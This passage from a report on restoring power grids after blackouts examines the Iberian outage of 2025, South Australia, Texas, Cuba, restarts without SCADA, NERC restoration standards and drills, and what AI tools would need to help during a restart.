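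Operators can restore load in larger first blocks when a neighbouring grid is still running. Spain's first reconnection, at Irun, was 31 MW, with the French grid holding the frequency. The Portuguese operators, relying only on a newly started plant, began with the blocks of about 5 MW that INESC TEC describes.

Portugal's only land neighbour is Spain, which was also blacked out. REN therefore depended on Castelo de Bode, a hydroelectric station, and Tapada do Outeiro, a gas-fired station near Porto. Within ten minutes of the collapse, it asked both to start. ENTSO-E's timeline records unsuccessful attempts before the plants succeeded at 16:11 and 17:26, but gives no reason for the failures. The first success came about three and a half hours after the requests, so neither plant would have met the three-hour limit that PJM sets for its black start units.

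REN then built an island around each plant. Its statement that day, *Power outage across the Iberian Peninsula affects Portugal* (2025), described a "very gradual process" that began near the two stations and spread to adjacent areas. REN was also preparing to supply hospitals, security forces, airports and transport first.

Outside power reached Portugal from France, through Spain. French power entered the Basque Country at 12:44. Spanish operators joined the Basque island to the Duero island at 17:49, and at about 18:30 the French supply reached the substation at Aldeadávila, near the Portuguese border. Six minutes later the operators energised the line to Pocinho in Portugal. By then Portugal had been without outside power for six hours, about half of its total restoration time. More tie lines followed during the evening. A faulty circuit breaker at the Spanish end delayed one until 02:37,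 and another stayed out of service until the next afternoon because it had been under maintenance when the grid collapsed.

Portugal still finished more than three and a half hours before Spain. This is weak evidence for rebuilding a grid from black start plants alone, because Portugal had less than a quarter of Spain's load to restore and had a strong outside supply for the second half of the work. The early hours are a fairer comparison. Spain had customers back on a firm supply 34 minutes after the collapse, while Portugal took more than three and a half hours to get its first black start plant running.

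More interconnection would not necessarily have shortened the outage. Damian Cortinas, who chairs ENTSO-E's board, told Reuters that doubling interconnection capacity would not have sped up the recovery, according to The Sun's *Iberian blackout first known caused by excessive voltage report says*. This fits the Spanish chronology, in which a few live lines were enough to start the work and the pace then depended more on starting power stations, keeping islands stable and reconnecting customers.

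### Failed starts and lost islands

Red Eléctrica had restoration plans for seven zones, each based on hydroelectric plants that could start without outside power. Many of these local starts failed. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, an account of the panel's final report, lists failures in Galicia, eastern Asturias, Cantabria, Levante, Toledo and Andalusia. Operators had to bring power into those areas from neighbouring zones.

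The places on that list fall in five of the seven planned zones. The other two, Aragón-Catalonia and Duero-France, were best placed to receive French power. The list may be incomplete, and a zone with a failed attempt may also have had successful ones. For example, an island based on hydroelectric plants in Asturias and Cantabria joined the Basque island at 18:43. But if France had also lost power, Spain would have had to rely on local starts that had failed in most of the country.

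The inquiry found that several plants required to black start couldn't do so stably. They joined the grid only after power reached them from another island, usually one fed from abroad. This slowed operators in building the network's "skeleton", from which they would later supply customers. The details are redacted in the published version. The inquiry asked 67 companies and other participants for permission to publish their information, and only one gave it.

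A plant may fail because its diesel generator doesn't start, because its governor can't hold a steady frequency alone, or because somebody adds too large a block of load. Only the last is a failure of judgment in the control room. The published documents don't show how often each occurred, which makes it harder to judge the operators' skill.

The panel identified renewable generation that operators couldn't control as one reason islands were hard to keep stable. Operators also couldn't see enough of the small-scale generation, such as rooftop solar, and the collapse came in the middle of a sunny spring day.

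Even the southern island, which was fed from Morocco, had to be restarted after an unexpected disconnection. It had been running for at most an hour and a half. Power Peak Digest also mentions repeated trips on certain lines. Operators had to expect that they might have to repeat steps they had already completed.

### Telephones and remote control

According to Power Magazine, the grid companies' own voice systems kept working throughout the restoration, but those at distribution companies and generators failed. The inquiry describes communication problems between distribution control centres and their field crews and, in some cases, between Red Eléctrica's control centre and those of the distribution companies. These problems delayed the restoration, though the companies eventually solved them.

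Several distribution companies also couldn't operate some of their substations remotely, even after power had returned and they had permission to reconnect customers. They had to send crews to switch by hand. This took longest in thinly populated areas, where the same amount of demand is spread over more substations that are further apart. The inquiry didn't report how many hours this added or why the equipment failed.

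These failures help explain why many customers still had no power after the transmission grid near them was live. They would also have limited any software directing the restoration, because even when a program picks the right district to reconnect, someone has to drive there if the remote control has failed.

### What faster switching might have prevented

The best evidence for more automation comes from the minutes before the collapse. Spanish operators were switching shunt reactors, which lower the voltage, by hand. Between 12:03 and 12:22, the grid oscillated twice, with power and voltage swinging rhythmically. Voltage dipped during these episodes, so operators disconnected some reactors to raise it.

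When the voltage rose again, operators needed to reconnect those reactors. According to the panel's slides, only about 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was in service at 12:32. The voltage began to rise rapidly at about that time, and the first large disconnection of generators came 57 seconds later. By 12:33:19 the peninsula was losing synchronism with the rest of the European grid. An operator had to notice the rise, choose a reactor and send the command to connect it, and there wasn't time to do this for the remaining capacity.

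The panel recommends automatic control of shunt reactors, which needs no AI. A controller can measure the voltage at a substation and connect the reactor when the voltage passes a set limit. The case for automatic control is strong because the right action is simple and a person is too slow to take it.

Automatic switching alone might not have been enough. Power Magazine reports that, in the panel's simulations, larger reserves of reactive power control could have prevented the cascade. Both faster reactors and generators can provide such reserves. Red Eléctrica (2025) argues that its reactors worked correctly and could never have replaced the continuous voltage control that power stations were supposed to provide. A reactor is either on or off, so it can't follow a changing voltage smoothly. In its response to the final report, Red Eléctrica (2026) also points to at least nine incorrect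 disconnections of generation, whereas the rules require the grid to survive only one failure.

Red Eléctrica has an interest in this argument, since it operated the reactors and scheduled the generators that control voltage. The inquiry accepts that the generators fell short, but it also criticises the scheduling. One generator scheduled to help control voltage in the south became unavailable the day before, and Red Eléctrica didn't replace it. After the oscillations, the company called on another, but it needed an hour and a half to start and wasn't ready when the grid collapsed.

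To calm the oscillations, the operators also reduced exports to France and reconnected internal lines, following a protocol agreed with the French grid company. The oscillations stopped, but the lines now carried less power, which raised the voltage. It was still within the permitted range, so the operators had no obvious sign that they were close to a collapse. Software could help by showing operators how much voltage control is left before they act, and the panel recommends making these reserves visible in real time.

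WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal on 28 April* (2026) quotes the panel as saying that some owners had no fault recordings for generators that disconnected before the blackout. The panel couldn't establish why those units tripped and had to estimate parts of the sequence of the collapse.

### How much credit training deserves

After the collapse, people had minutes or hours to make decisions instead of seconds. They decided which plants should get power first and brought in power from elsewhere when local plants failed to start. Between 17:49 and 19:53, the Spanish operators joined islands five times and began sending power to Portugal. None of the published accounts mentions a second total collapse.

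The restoration is good evidence that people can restart a large modern grid even when several of the plants they were counting on fail, but it is much weaker evidence that training was the reason they succeeded. ENTSO-E publicly congratulated both grid companies on the speed of the recovery, and the Spanish inquiry reports that experts considered it exemplary. But the inquiry's published chapters on the restoration don't attribute the success to drills or simulator training, and they don't compare how well different control rooms performed.

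The final report discusses training mainly as something to improve. According to Power Magazine's summary, the panel wants grid companies, distribution companies and important grid users to train together at least every three years. They should practise deciding who controls the frequency, picking up load and reconnecting islands. The stated aim is to avoid conflicts and misunderstandings that can seriously delay a restart. Operators may therefore know their own company's part well but have too little practice working with the other organisations.

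The operators also had advantages unrelated to their skill. France and Morocco still had power, no storm had brought down lines, and the weather was mild. Restarting the grid in a cold January, after storm damage and without power from a neighbouring country, would be much harder. To separate the effect of training from these conditions, researchers would need records of individual decisions, or simulator trials in which crews with different amounts of practice respond to the same simulated blackout.

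### Recommendations and progress since

The panel's recommendations on restoration deal with the failures of that day. Power Magazine lists these among them:

- Black start plants should undergo realistic tests every three years, including running alone on an island. The tests should use different generator settings and particular kinds of load, such as hydroelectric pumps or batteries.
- Grid companies and important generators should have voice and data links that work for at least 24 hours without the grid and don't depend on public telephone networks.
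- Clear rules should govern when small solar plants may reconnect, so that they don't upset a newly formed island.

A 24-hour reserve would have lasted the 16 hours Spain needed to restore its transmission grid, but it would have run out shortly before the last distribution company fully recovered. The recommendations are voluntary, and the panel has no mandate to check whether anyone follows them.

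Spain has moved faster on preventing another collapse than on improving the restart. Soon after the blackout, Red Eléctrica began scheduling more generators that can control voltage. In June 2025, the regulator revised the voltage control rules to let wind and solar plants take part. The restoration rules date from 2009. The government inquiry proposed updating them to penalize plants that fail to deliver and to accommodate new black start technologies.

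In March 2026 the regulator, CNMC, reported in its *Informe de recomendaciones y medidas propuestas a raíz del incidente eléctrico* that a new procedure for black start was still in preparation. It would pay the plants that start islands, define which plants must be able to do so and require regular tests. A royal decree of November 2025 had also required CNMC to complete a special inspection of the restoration capabilities of every company involved. That inspection could establish why so many local starts failed, if CNMC publishes enough of the results. CNMC added that the new procedure won't fix the telephones or remote controls, so distribution and transmission companies have to examine their own equipment.

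Portugal's energy regulator instructed REN to contract two more black start plants, the news agency Lusa (2026) reported in February. Pedro Amaral Jorge, an industry representative, doubted that this would solve the problem. He argued that more plants mean more islands to coordinate and synchronise, and that a mistake could bring the grid down again during the recovery. His concern is reasonable, but operators don't have to use every plant. REN had only two on the day of the blackout, so it had little to fall back on when attempts failed. Extra plants will help most if they are tested often and the operators practise with them.

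The final report contains 23 recommendations, according to the Portuguese government's *Blackout* (2026). The Portugal Post (2026) reported that, by May 2026, the ministry said it had carried out or was working on 90% of them. More frequent black start tests were among the remaining priorities.

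## When start-up generators, communications or control-room data fail

Many of Spain's local black starts failed in April 2025, and nobody has yet published a full explanation. A similar failure in South Australia on 28 September 2016 is easier to study, because the Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) traced it to one circuit breaker and the order in which people had closed the switches around it.

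### A black start plant that had passed its tests

Tornadoes damaged three transmission lines in South Australia on the afternoon of 28 September 2016. Nine wind farms cut their output after repeated dips in voltage, and the main tie line to Victoria disconnected under the extra flow. The whole state, about 850,000 customers, lost power at 16:18. Times are from AEMO's *Black System South Australia 28 September 2016* (2017) and are in eastern Australian time, half an hour ahead of local time.

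AEMO had contracts with two black start plants, Quarantine and Mintaro. At 16:30 it agreed with ElectraNet, which runs the state's transmission grid, to start Quarantine and bring in power from Victoria at the same time, so that the restart could continue if one attempt failed. Both sources would supply start-up power to large thermal units at Torrens Island.

Quarantine starts in two stages. A small generator runs first and supplies a larger one, unit 5, which can then energise equipment at other power stations. The small generator started as planned, but when ElectraNet connected it to unit 5's transformers, they drew a large inrush current and unit 5's breaker tripped. Operators tried three times to close the breaker, which used up its stored energy. It then couldn't move until ElectraNet's staff reset it at the switchyard the next morning.

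Unit 5 had started successfully in earlier tests, when ElectraNet closed the breakers between the two generators before starting the small one. The voltage then rose gradually, which avoided the surge. On the day of the blackout, ElectraNet followed its emergency procedure, which brought the small generator to full voltage before connecting the transformers in one step.

ElectraNet had two procedures because it wanted to protect a customer's equipment from abnormal voltages. For tests, it opened an isolator, a switch that people can operate only when both sides are dead. This works in a test because the switchyard shuts down again at the end. In a real restart the switchyard stays live, so the emergency procedure used circuit breakers. AEMO had copies of both procedures, but none of the staff involved in testing at AEMO or at Origin Energy, the plant's operator, knew they differed.

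The tests showed that the machines worked, but nobody had tried the emergency procedure. Repeating the same test more often wouldn't have revealed the problem. Rehearsing the emergency procedure would have, and carefully comparing the two documents might have. Software could make that comparison with little effort, but it would have to account for the fact that the order of two switching steps determines the size of the inrush current.

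### What the operators used instead

The small generator at Quarantine supplied limited power to Torrens Island from 17:13, but not enough to restart the large units there. Origin Energy offered to run several of its small generators together in place of unit 5. AEMO declined because nobody had tested this and the risks were unknown. That was sensible because power from Victoria was on its way. If no neighbouring grid had been able to supply power, the same offer might have been the best option.

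Switching along the Victorian route began at 17:23 and reached Torrens Island at 18:28. The first units there got clearance to restart at 18:54. AEMO estimates that they would have got clearance at 17:30 if Quarantine had worked. It describes this as about an hour earlier, but the difference is 84 minutes.

Mintaro, the second black start plant, had failed within seconds of the blackout. Its emergency diesel generator started automatically and ran for five seconds before an electrical fault, probably caused by lightning, wrecked its windings. AEMO concluded that this didn't delay the restart, because Mintaro is too small and too far from Torrens Island to start the large units there on its own. It could have helped by starting other small plants first, but Quarantine's unit 5 was out of action and the Dry Creek plant couldn't start because of faults in its switchboards.

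Three local generators restored supply to the Port Lincoln area at 19:15. All three had passed test runs the day before the storm. Shortly before 01:00, two tripped in the extreme weather, and the operator shut down the third because it couldn't hold a steady frequency, leaving the area without power again. The area didn't fully recover until the evening of 30 September, after crews had repaired the transmission line.

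By midnight on the first day, AEMO had restored 80 to 90% of the load it could restore. AEMO compares this with Turkey in 2015, where operators restored 80% in six and a half hours. But the Australian percentage leaves out the north of the state, where damaged lines made restoration impossible. The restored load was about 64% of demand at the same time the day before.

In its *Black System Event Compliance Report*, the Australian Energy Regulator found no specific breaches of the rules in the restoration. Following the rules was evidently not enough to reveal the mismatch between the two procedures.

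### Texas and its gas-fired black start units

The Texas grid came close to a total blackout in February 2021, when several of its black start units were already unavailable. The *February 2021 Cold Weather Report*, from a joint inquiry by FERC, regional bodies and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), describes how extreme cold shut down power plants and gas wells across the state. Shortly before 2 a.m. on 15 February, the grid's frequency stayed below 59.4 hertz for about four and a half minutes. Had it stayed there for nine minutes, relays would have disconnected about 17,000 MW of generation, which could have blacked out the whole grid.

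ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid, had 28 black start units. At about 1:45 a.m., four of them were out of service or had failed to start, and two more could run only at reduced output. The missing capacity was 242 MW, or 14% of the total.

Over the cold spell, 82% of the black start units shut down, failed to start or lost some output at least once. They weren't all unavailable at the same time, so this figure doesn't show how many the operators could have used at 2 a.m. But the 14% figure probably makes the operators' position look better than it was, because the units would have had to keep running through a long restart in the same cold. All 28 units also used gas as their main fuel, and a blackout would have cut the electricity to gas wells and processing plants.

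Some of the units could also burn oil. FERC and NERC's *Blackstart and Next-Start Resource Availability in the Texas Interconnection* (2023), a follow-up study of nine electricity and gas companies, shows why this backup was less reliable than it seemed. One company described units that had to run on gas before they could switch to oil, or that needed outside power to start on oil. Several companies warned that their units burn oil faster than trucks can replace it. ERCOT planned to require 72 hours of backup fuel on site in contracts from 2024, with exemptions if it couldn't find enough suitable plants.

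ERCOT had used software to help choose its black start units and simulations to confirm that it had enough, but the simulations assumed that gas would keep flowing throughout the blackout. People made the same kind of mistake at Quarantine, where they checked the plan under easier conditions than a real blackout would bring.

The study also found that operators might struggle to replace a failed black start unit. The substitute must hold the frequency constant by itself, without the droop that lets generators on a normal grid share changes in load. One transmission company said no verified list of such generators existed and it had had difficulties with plants whose staff were unfamiliar with running this way. ERCOT planned to keep a list of additional units that could black start.

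Outside help would also have been harder to use than in South Australia. Texas has no alternating-current connection to the neighbouring US grids or Mexico, only direct-current ties of about 1,220 MW. Some direct-current ties need a live grid at both ends to carry power, which is why AEMO couldn't use its second link to Victoria.

FERC and NERC recommended that black start units prove they can start entirely on their backup fuel, and that the electricity and gas industries write a joint restoration plan. Henry explains in *Blackstart Capability Study* that a later winter storm, in December 2022, prompted a similar review for the rest of the United States. NERC published that review as *Blackstart Resource Availability and Readiness in the Eastern and Western Interconnections* (2025).

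### Repeated collapses in Cuba

By September 2026, Cuba's national grid had collapsed at least twelve times in about two years. Castillo counted the 14 July collapse as the tenth in that period and the fifth of the year (*Cuba Faces Another Nationwide Power Outage as Energy System Crumbles*, 2026). Delgado reported the sixth of the year on 2 August (*Cuba Faces Another Nationwide Blackout as Energy System Collapses Again*, 2026), and Xinhua reported that the grid went down again on 18 September (*Cuba suffers another nationwide blackout*, 2026).

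Cuban operators must have more recent experience of restarting a national grid than almost anyone else, but their restarts have still been slow, and the grid hasn't stayed up for long. Vasquez (2026) reported in *Cuba Faces Prolonged Blackout Nearly 24 Hours After National Grid Collapse* that most of the country was still dark nearly 24 hours after the collapse of 6 July. The next total blackout came eight days after that collapse.

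Shortages of fuel and working equipment could explain this even if the operators are skilled. The United States tightened its restrictions on oil for Cuba in January 2026. Between then and mid-September, Cuba received only one major shipment of Russian crude, about 100,000 tonnes, according to Xinhua. Its power stations are also old. When operators need almost every available megawatt to serve customers, they have little left to cover the loss of a unit, so one more breakdown can bring the grid down again.

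The immediate causes are less clear. According to *Massive Blackout* (Jimenez, 2026), the state utility reported no faults on 6 July in the thermal units that were running when the grid collapsed. This makes a sudden breakdown at one of those plants less likely, but it isn't evidence that an operator made a mistake. Parts of western Cuba had already lost power before the collapses of 2 August and 18 September, so the operators were dealing with a weakened grid both times.

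Cuba's repeated restarts could show whether crews get better at restarting a grid with practice. Researchers would need the timing of each step in each restart and the fuel and power stations available that day, which the utility's short public statements don't include. Total restoration times alone would be misleading, because fuel has become scarcer while the operators have gained experience.

### Restarting a grid without SCADA

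A plan can also fail because operators can't see or switch the grid from the control room. FERC (2016) found the restoration plans of nine utilities thorough and detailed, but left open what would happen if SCADA failed during a restart. FERC and NERC staff then studied this question with eight companies and reported the results in FERC (2017).

All eight companies volunteered, and the study team had looked for large, competent ones, including some with experience of blackouts, hurricanes or severe winter storms. The team read their procedures, visited them and discussed several scenarios, from losing data from a few substations to losing SCADA or the energy management system completely. It didn't test a restart with either system switched off, so the findings describe what well-prepared companies expected to be able to do.

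All eight companies expected to be able to carry out their restoration plans without SCADA, but they expected the restart to take longer. Crews can use the equipment at power stations and substations to start black start units and synchronise islands. The companies estimated that recovery from a widespread blackout might take more than a day even with SCADA, and the review gives no figure for the extra delay without it.

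Much of the delay comes from sending crews to the substations to take readings and operate switches that the control room would normally handle remotely. Once the switching at a substation is finished, some companies send other staff to watch the meters so that the people qualified to switch can move on. Power stations report the frequency by telephone or radio.

The control room needs more people too. Some companies assign staff to keep a log or to use coloured pins to mark breaker positions on paper diagrams. Others track each island's load and spare generation in a spreadsheet. Staff may also have to convert substation readings, because the meters there generally show amperes while control rooms work in megawatts.

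Reconnecting customers becomes especially laborious because the operator has to coordinate the substation crew and the power station, and ask each of them what happened to the voltage and frequency after each block of load. Any misheard number or lost call delays the next block.

The companies also had to plan for problems away from the control room. Field crews usually work 12-hour shifts, or up to 16 hours in an emergency, and many substations have no food, water or toilets. One company had arranged helicopters in case traffic blocked the roads. Another pointed out that a contract for emergency fuel is little help if the supplier's trucks are stuck behind electric garage doors or the pumps that fill them have no power.

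Communications are a weak point because a restart without SCADA depends heavily on people talking to each other. The companies expected public mobile networks to be overloaded. Satellite phones would still work, but their capacity is limited and the delay makes conversation harder. Most companies preferred to own their backup systems so that they wouldn't depend on anyone else during a crisis. Spain's experience in 2025 supports this preference, since the grid companies' own voice systems kept working when others failed.

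Losing control-room software becomes a bigger problem as more of the grid is restored. In the early stages, when the state estimator can't run anyway, operators can compare reported voltages with results from studies done before the blackout. Once several islands are running, operators need to know whether the grid could survive another failure, and the programs that normally calculate this depend on SCADA. Some companies said they might keep the islands separate until the data returned, so that another failure would black out a smaller area. However, they would go without the extra stability that comes from joining the islands.

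FERC made five recommendations:

- Check that backup voice systems can handle the heavier traffic, and practise using them.
- Plan for the extra field and control room staff, including their food, shelter and transport.
- Provide backup power at important substations for longer than their batteries last.
- Prepare analysis tools that work without SCADA, such as a model that engineers can update by hand.
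- Include the loss of SCADA or the energy management system in restoration training.

The last recommendation addresses a gap in training. Most companies had trained operators for a loss of SCADA on a normal day but hadn't included it in their restoration exercises. They had good reasons to think they could restore the grid without SCADA, but few had tried it, even in a simulation.

### What Ukraine's recovery showed

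In December 2015, regional electricity companies in Ukraine lost remote control of their substations and many customers lost power. Crews drove to the substations and restored it by hand within hours. FERC cites the event as one reason for its study.

The recovery is strong evidence that local crews can reconnect customers without remote control. It required equipment that people could operate by hand and staff who knew how to use it, and automation should preserve both.

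It is much weaker evidence about a restart from a total blackout, because Ukraine's transmission grid still had power. The crews could reconnect to a strong supply, so they didn't have to start a power station, keep a small island's frequency steady or synchronise two islands. These steps need much closer coordination, and a failure in any of them can undo the earlier work.

### What an AI tool would need during a blackout

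AI might be able to do some of the work that the eight companies assigned to extra staff. It could turn spoken reports into a log, update a diagram of the grid, flag a voltage reading that doesn't fit with those nearby, or calculate the size of the next load block. To be useful, it would need electricity, communications, recent measurements and a model that matches the damaged grid.

The control centre should have electricity, since all eight companies had backup generators for their control centres, data centres and main communications sites. A tool running on the company's own servers could use the same supply if the company had sized its generators and fuel stores to cover those servers and their cooling.

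Measurements are harder to guarantee. The equipment that sends data from a substation runs on the substation's battery, which is typically designed to last eight hours. If a restart takes much longer, as Spain's did, substations that were reporting at first may stop sending data. An AI tool could therefore have less information late in the first day than an hour after the collapse, at least about the parts of the grid still without power.

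Phasor measurement units, which record voltage and phase, give some companies a second source of data. Most of the eight companies received the readings through a system separate from SCADA. One company's reliability coordinator could use them to find small islands that had survived the collapse. An AI tool could use them too, but only from substations that had the instruments and still had power and communications.

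If staff have to type in readings from telephone calls, the software's speed matters much less than the crews' speed. One company planned to build a model of its grid that engineers could update by hand every few hours. Engineers might be able to use such a model to study which islands to join next, but it would be far too slow for managing the frequency of a small island as customers reconnect.

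The model also has to include the facts that determine whether a step will work. If it left out the inrush current at Quarantine, a tool could recommend the same switching sequence that failed. If it assumed a steady gas supply in Texas, the tool could route start-up power from a plant that was about to run out of fuel. Someone would have to notice the mistake and correct the model, perhaps in the middle of the restart, because better optimisation wouldn't fix it.

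### Inside the control centre or in the cloud

Some AI tools run on a company's own computers, and others send each request to a distant data centre. The two would fail in different ways during a blackout. FERC's review didn't examine AI tools, so the comparison below is an inference from its findings on backup power and communications.

| Need | Software in the control centre | Software in the cloud |
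|---|---|---|
| Electricity | The centre's backup generators | The data centre's supply, which may be outside the blackout |
| Connection to the operators | The company's internal network | An outside link that may be overloaded or down |
| Measurements | SCADA, or readings that staff type in | The same readings, sent over the outside link |
| Computing power | Limited to the equipment on site | Much greater, while the link works |
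| Loss of the control centre | Stops the tool, unless a backup centre has a copy | Leaves the tool running, if operators can reach it from elsewhere |

Software running inside the control centre looks like the safer source of help in the first hours of a restart, because operators may be unable to connect to a data centre in another country even if it has power. A private fibre or satellite link improves the chances of connecting, but it needs backup power at every point along the route and enough capacity for both people and software.

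If the tool runs locally but shares servers or a network with SCADA, one fault can disable both. And if nobody knows why SCADA failed, operators may have good reason to distrust any other software connected to it. A separate computer with its own copy of the grid model would avoid some of these problems. FERC describes a similar practice, in which a small third energy management system receives a limited set of substation data when the main system is unavailable.

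A cloud tool could still be valuable before a blackout. Engineers could use it to study thousands of possible failures, then store the most useful plans on site and print them so they would be available without a connection. They could also use it to look for contradictions between test procedures and emergency procedures, such as the one that nobody noticed in South Australia.

Nobody appears to have published a test that compares local and cloud AI tools during a simulated blackout, though one would be fairly simple to set up on a training simulator. Crews could restart the same grid with a local tool, a cloud tool or no AI, while instructors cut the outside links, removed substations from the screen as their batteries ran out, and introduced a black start failure that the model didn't predict.

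## The rules, tests and drills that keep operators ready

The blackout of August 2003 cut power to about 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Canada. Grid companies there already wrote restoration plans, but no law required them to. In 2005 Congress passed the Energy Policy Act, which led to binding reliability standards for the whole industry. NERC writes the standards and FERC approves them for the United States. FERC approved the first set in 2007, according to its *Report on the Entity Joint Review of Restoration and Recovery Plans* (2016).

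Those first standards required companies to have a restoration plan, test it and train their operators. FERC wanted more detail and told NERC to set time frames for training and to prepare operators for unforeseen events as well as expected ones. It approved the revised standards in March 2011. The order, published in the Federal Register as *System Restoration Reliability Standards* (2011), gave companies about two years to prepare, so the stricter rules took effect a decade after the blackout.

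NERC's board adopted the current versions, EOP-005-3 and EOP-006-3, in February 2017. *Standards Update* (Coyne, August 2026) lists no replacement for them, either among the standards due to take effect over the next few years or among the drafts open for comment. NERC expects to spend most of the next three years on large computing loads, cloud technology, AI tools and a new process for writing standards, according to its draft *Reliability Standards Development Plan 2027-2029* (2026). It is also postponing its ten-year reviews of older standards until that process is in place, probably in late 2027. Operators will probably be training under the 2017 rules for some time.

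### What companies must do, and how often

NERC's standard EOP-005-3, *System Restoration from Blackstart Resources*, places most of its duties on transmission operators. Each operator must have a restoration plan approved by its reliability coordinator and keep a copy in its main and backup control rooms. The plan lists the black start units, the cranking paths and the first switching steps. It also sets voltage and frequency limits for the restart and describes how nuclear plants will get outside power. It must cover the restoration until operators no longer have to choose which customers to reconnect next based on the need to control frequency or voltage.

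EOP-006-3, NERC's *System Restoration Coordination*, covers the reliability coordinators. Between them, the two standards set these minimum intervals:

| Duty | Who does it | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Review the restoration plan | Transmission operator | Every year |
| Verify that the plan works | Transmission operator | Every five years |
| Test each black start unit | The plant's operator | Every three calendar years |
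| Train control room operators in restoration | Transmission operator, reliability coordinator | Every year, with no minimum hours |
| Train field switching staff in unusual restoration tasks | Transmission and distribution companies | Two hours every two calendar years |
| Train the plant staff who start black start units | The plant's operator | Two hours every two calendar years |
| Hold restoration drills | Reliability coordinator | Two every calendar year |
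| Invite each transmission operator and power plant operator in the plans to a drill | Reliability coordinator | Once every two calendar years |

A company can verify its plan through simulations, tests or analysis of a real event. It must show that the black start units can energise the cranking paths and pick up the first loads, and that operators will have enough load and generation, in the right places, to control voltage and frequency.

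The test of a black start unit is more limited. The unit must start while isolated from the grid and then energise a busbar. If energising a busbar isn't possible during the test, staff can instead check that the breaker's closing circuit would work. They don't have to energise the cranking path or start another plant. EOP-005-3 requires written start-up procedures, but it doesn't say that a test must follow the same switching sequence as a real restart. The Quarantine power station in South Australia, which worked under different rules, passed its tests but then failed in a real restart because the switching sequence was different.

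Yearly training for control room operators has to cover the plan, restoration priorities, building cranking paths, synchronising, and handing control back to the balancing authority, the organisation that matches supply and demand in normal times. The standard doesn't require a simulator or a pass mark, so a company could meet it with a short classroom course.

Field staff need training only if the plan gives them "unique tasks" outside their normal work. In 2010, FERC worried that companies might not know what this meant. NERC replied that the words had their dictionary meaning and gave operating a synchroscope as an example. The person reading that dial may have only a second or two to close the breaker safely. The rule guarantees these staff an average of one hour of restoration training a year for all their unique tasks combined.

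### How often an operator actually practises

The reliability coordinator, which may oversee dozens of companies, must hold two drills a year, but it has to invite each company only once every two calendar years. A company could take part in January 2025 and not again until December 2027, nearly three years later, without anyone breaking the rule. Companies must attend when invited, but the standard doesn't specify which of their operators should go. A control room needs several crews to cover every shift, so an operator could miss the drill altogether and still receive the yearly training.

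These are minimums, and good companies exceed them. FERC found that some of the nine companies it reviewed ran extra drills so that operators could train for different kinds of blackout. It also found that companies typically drilled in both spring and autumn.

Drills also check the reliability coordinator's own plan. FERC considered requiring coordinators to verify their plans separately, as transmission operators do. The industry objected that this would duplicate work, and FERC agreed that the drills and the transmission operators' own checks were enough. A smooth drill therefore counts in favour of both the people and the plan, even if the scenario was easy.

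Two further standards cover the general competence of control-room operators. One, PER-003-2, requires transmission operators and reliability coordinators to staff their real-time desks with people who hold a NERC certificate. These operators earn the certificate by passing an exam that includes emergency operations, and they keep it through continuing education. The exam can test whether they know why an unloaded line raises the voltage, but not whether they would choose the right line ten hours into a restart.

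PER-005-2 comes closer to testing ability. Each company has to list the real-time tasks that matter for reliability, train its operators in them and verify at least once that each operator can perform the tasks assigned to them. If the list includes building a cranking path, the company has to check that the operators assigned to that task can do it. It needn't repeat the check unless the task changes, even though seldom-used skills are the most likely to fade.

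PER-005-2 also requires emergency training on a simulator or similar technology, but only for companies responsible for operating limits whose violation could set off cascading outages. Here too, each company decides how much of the training deals with a total blackout.

### What the reviews found

In 2014, staff from FERC, NERC and the regional bodies began reviewing the plans of nine companies. They read the plans, questioned the people who wrote them and watched several drills. Every company had simulated its plan, typically including alternative cranking paths and the loss of one black start unit. Many had also arranged for extra staff to run studies during a restart so that operators could concentrate on switching.

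The companies were less sure how long a restart would take. Some had set targets ranging from seven to 16 hours for restoring their own systems. These targets assumed that nearly everything would go to plan, and most companies needed longer in simulations. Only a few modelled cold load pickup when reconnecting customers.

The reviewers wanted companies to verify a plan again after any important change, such as a new black start unit. The rules allowed a company to change its plan and then wait up to five years to verify that the new version worked. All nine companies voluntarily did more than the rules required. NERC (2017) responded by clarifying that companies must send a changed plan to their reliability coordinator within 90 days of an unplanned permanent change to the grid, and before a planned one. It didn't require companies to verify the changed plan sooner, so the five-year interval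 still applies.

The reviewers also had doubts about the black start tests. Some companies already ran a fuller version, in which they isolated the whole cranking path, energised it from the black start unit and used it to start the next plant. This is a much better test because the next plant may have 10,000-horsepower motors, and the crews at both ends have to coordinate with the control room. A panel of independent experts had recommended making companies test under real black start conditions. FERC's reviewers asked only for further study, since in many places nobody can isolate the path without cutting off customers. That is a fair objection to a universal rule, but it doesn't explain why companies that can isolate the path shouldn't have to run the fuller test. The 2017 revision kept the simpler test.

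NERC did accept a recommendation on training. The reviewers had noticed that drills tended to leave the return of control to the balancing authority until the end, when there might be little time for it. The 2017 standard made this handover a compulsory training topic.

In a 2025 review of cold weather, NERC reported that more than 150 designated black start units, with about 19,000 MW of capacity, had outages during Winter Storm Elliott in December 2022. The storm lasted several days and the units didn't all fail at the same time, so operators would have lacked less than that total at any one moment. Still, only three of the 11 reliability coordinators surveyed had set criteria for how much backup fuel a unit must have and how long it must be able to run.

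The same review found that restoration plans did not clearly state how long a black start unit could stand idle in freezing weather before it needed extra protection to start. NERC's cold-weather standard covers how plants operate in extreme cold, but doesn't specifically address a blackout that cuts power to the equipment protecting them from the cold. A plant could comply with that standard, pass its black start tests and still freeze while waiting for its turn to start. The reviewers' recommendations included simulator training on restarts in extreme cold.

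### Inside a drill

The reliability coordinator starts planning a large drill several months ahead. It usually picks spring or autumn, when demand is low and companies can spare their operators. Company representatives go through the scenario in advance and remove problems that might disrupt the exercise. The operators attend refresher training, then receive a description of the blackout, including whether it is total or partial, and a form for tracking which generators and lines are back in service.

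Most of the companies that FERC reviewed use a training simulator, which runs a model of the grid behind a copy of the control room software. The company can load it with a snapshot of real SCADA data, so operators see their own network on familiar screens. When they close a simulated breaker, the model calculates the new conditions and updates the display. In other exercises, operators sit around a table and talk through each step. These are good for finding disagreements about who does what, but they don't give operators practice at keeping the frequency steady.

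In the drills that FERC's reviewers watched, the reliability coordinators began by arranging outside power for the nuclear plants. They worked out with the transmission operators which black start units could supply it and by what route, sometimes across several companies' networks. The transmission operators then started generators to steady the frequency and switched reactive equipment to control the voltage. In some drills the coordinator had the high-voltage backbone energised early, and each company drew power from it to rebuild its own area.

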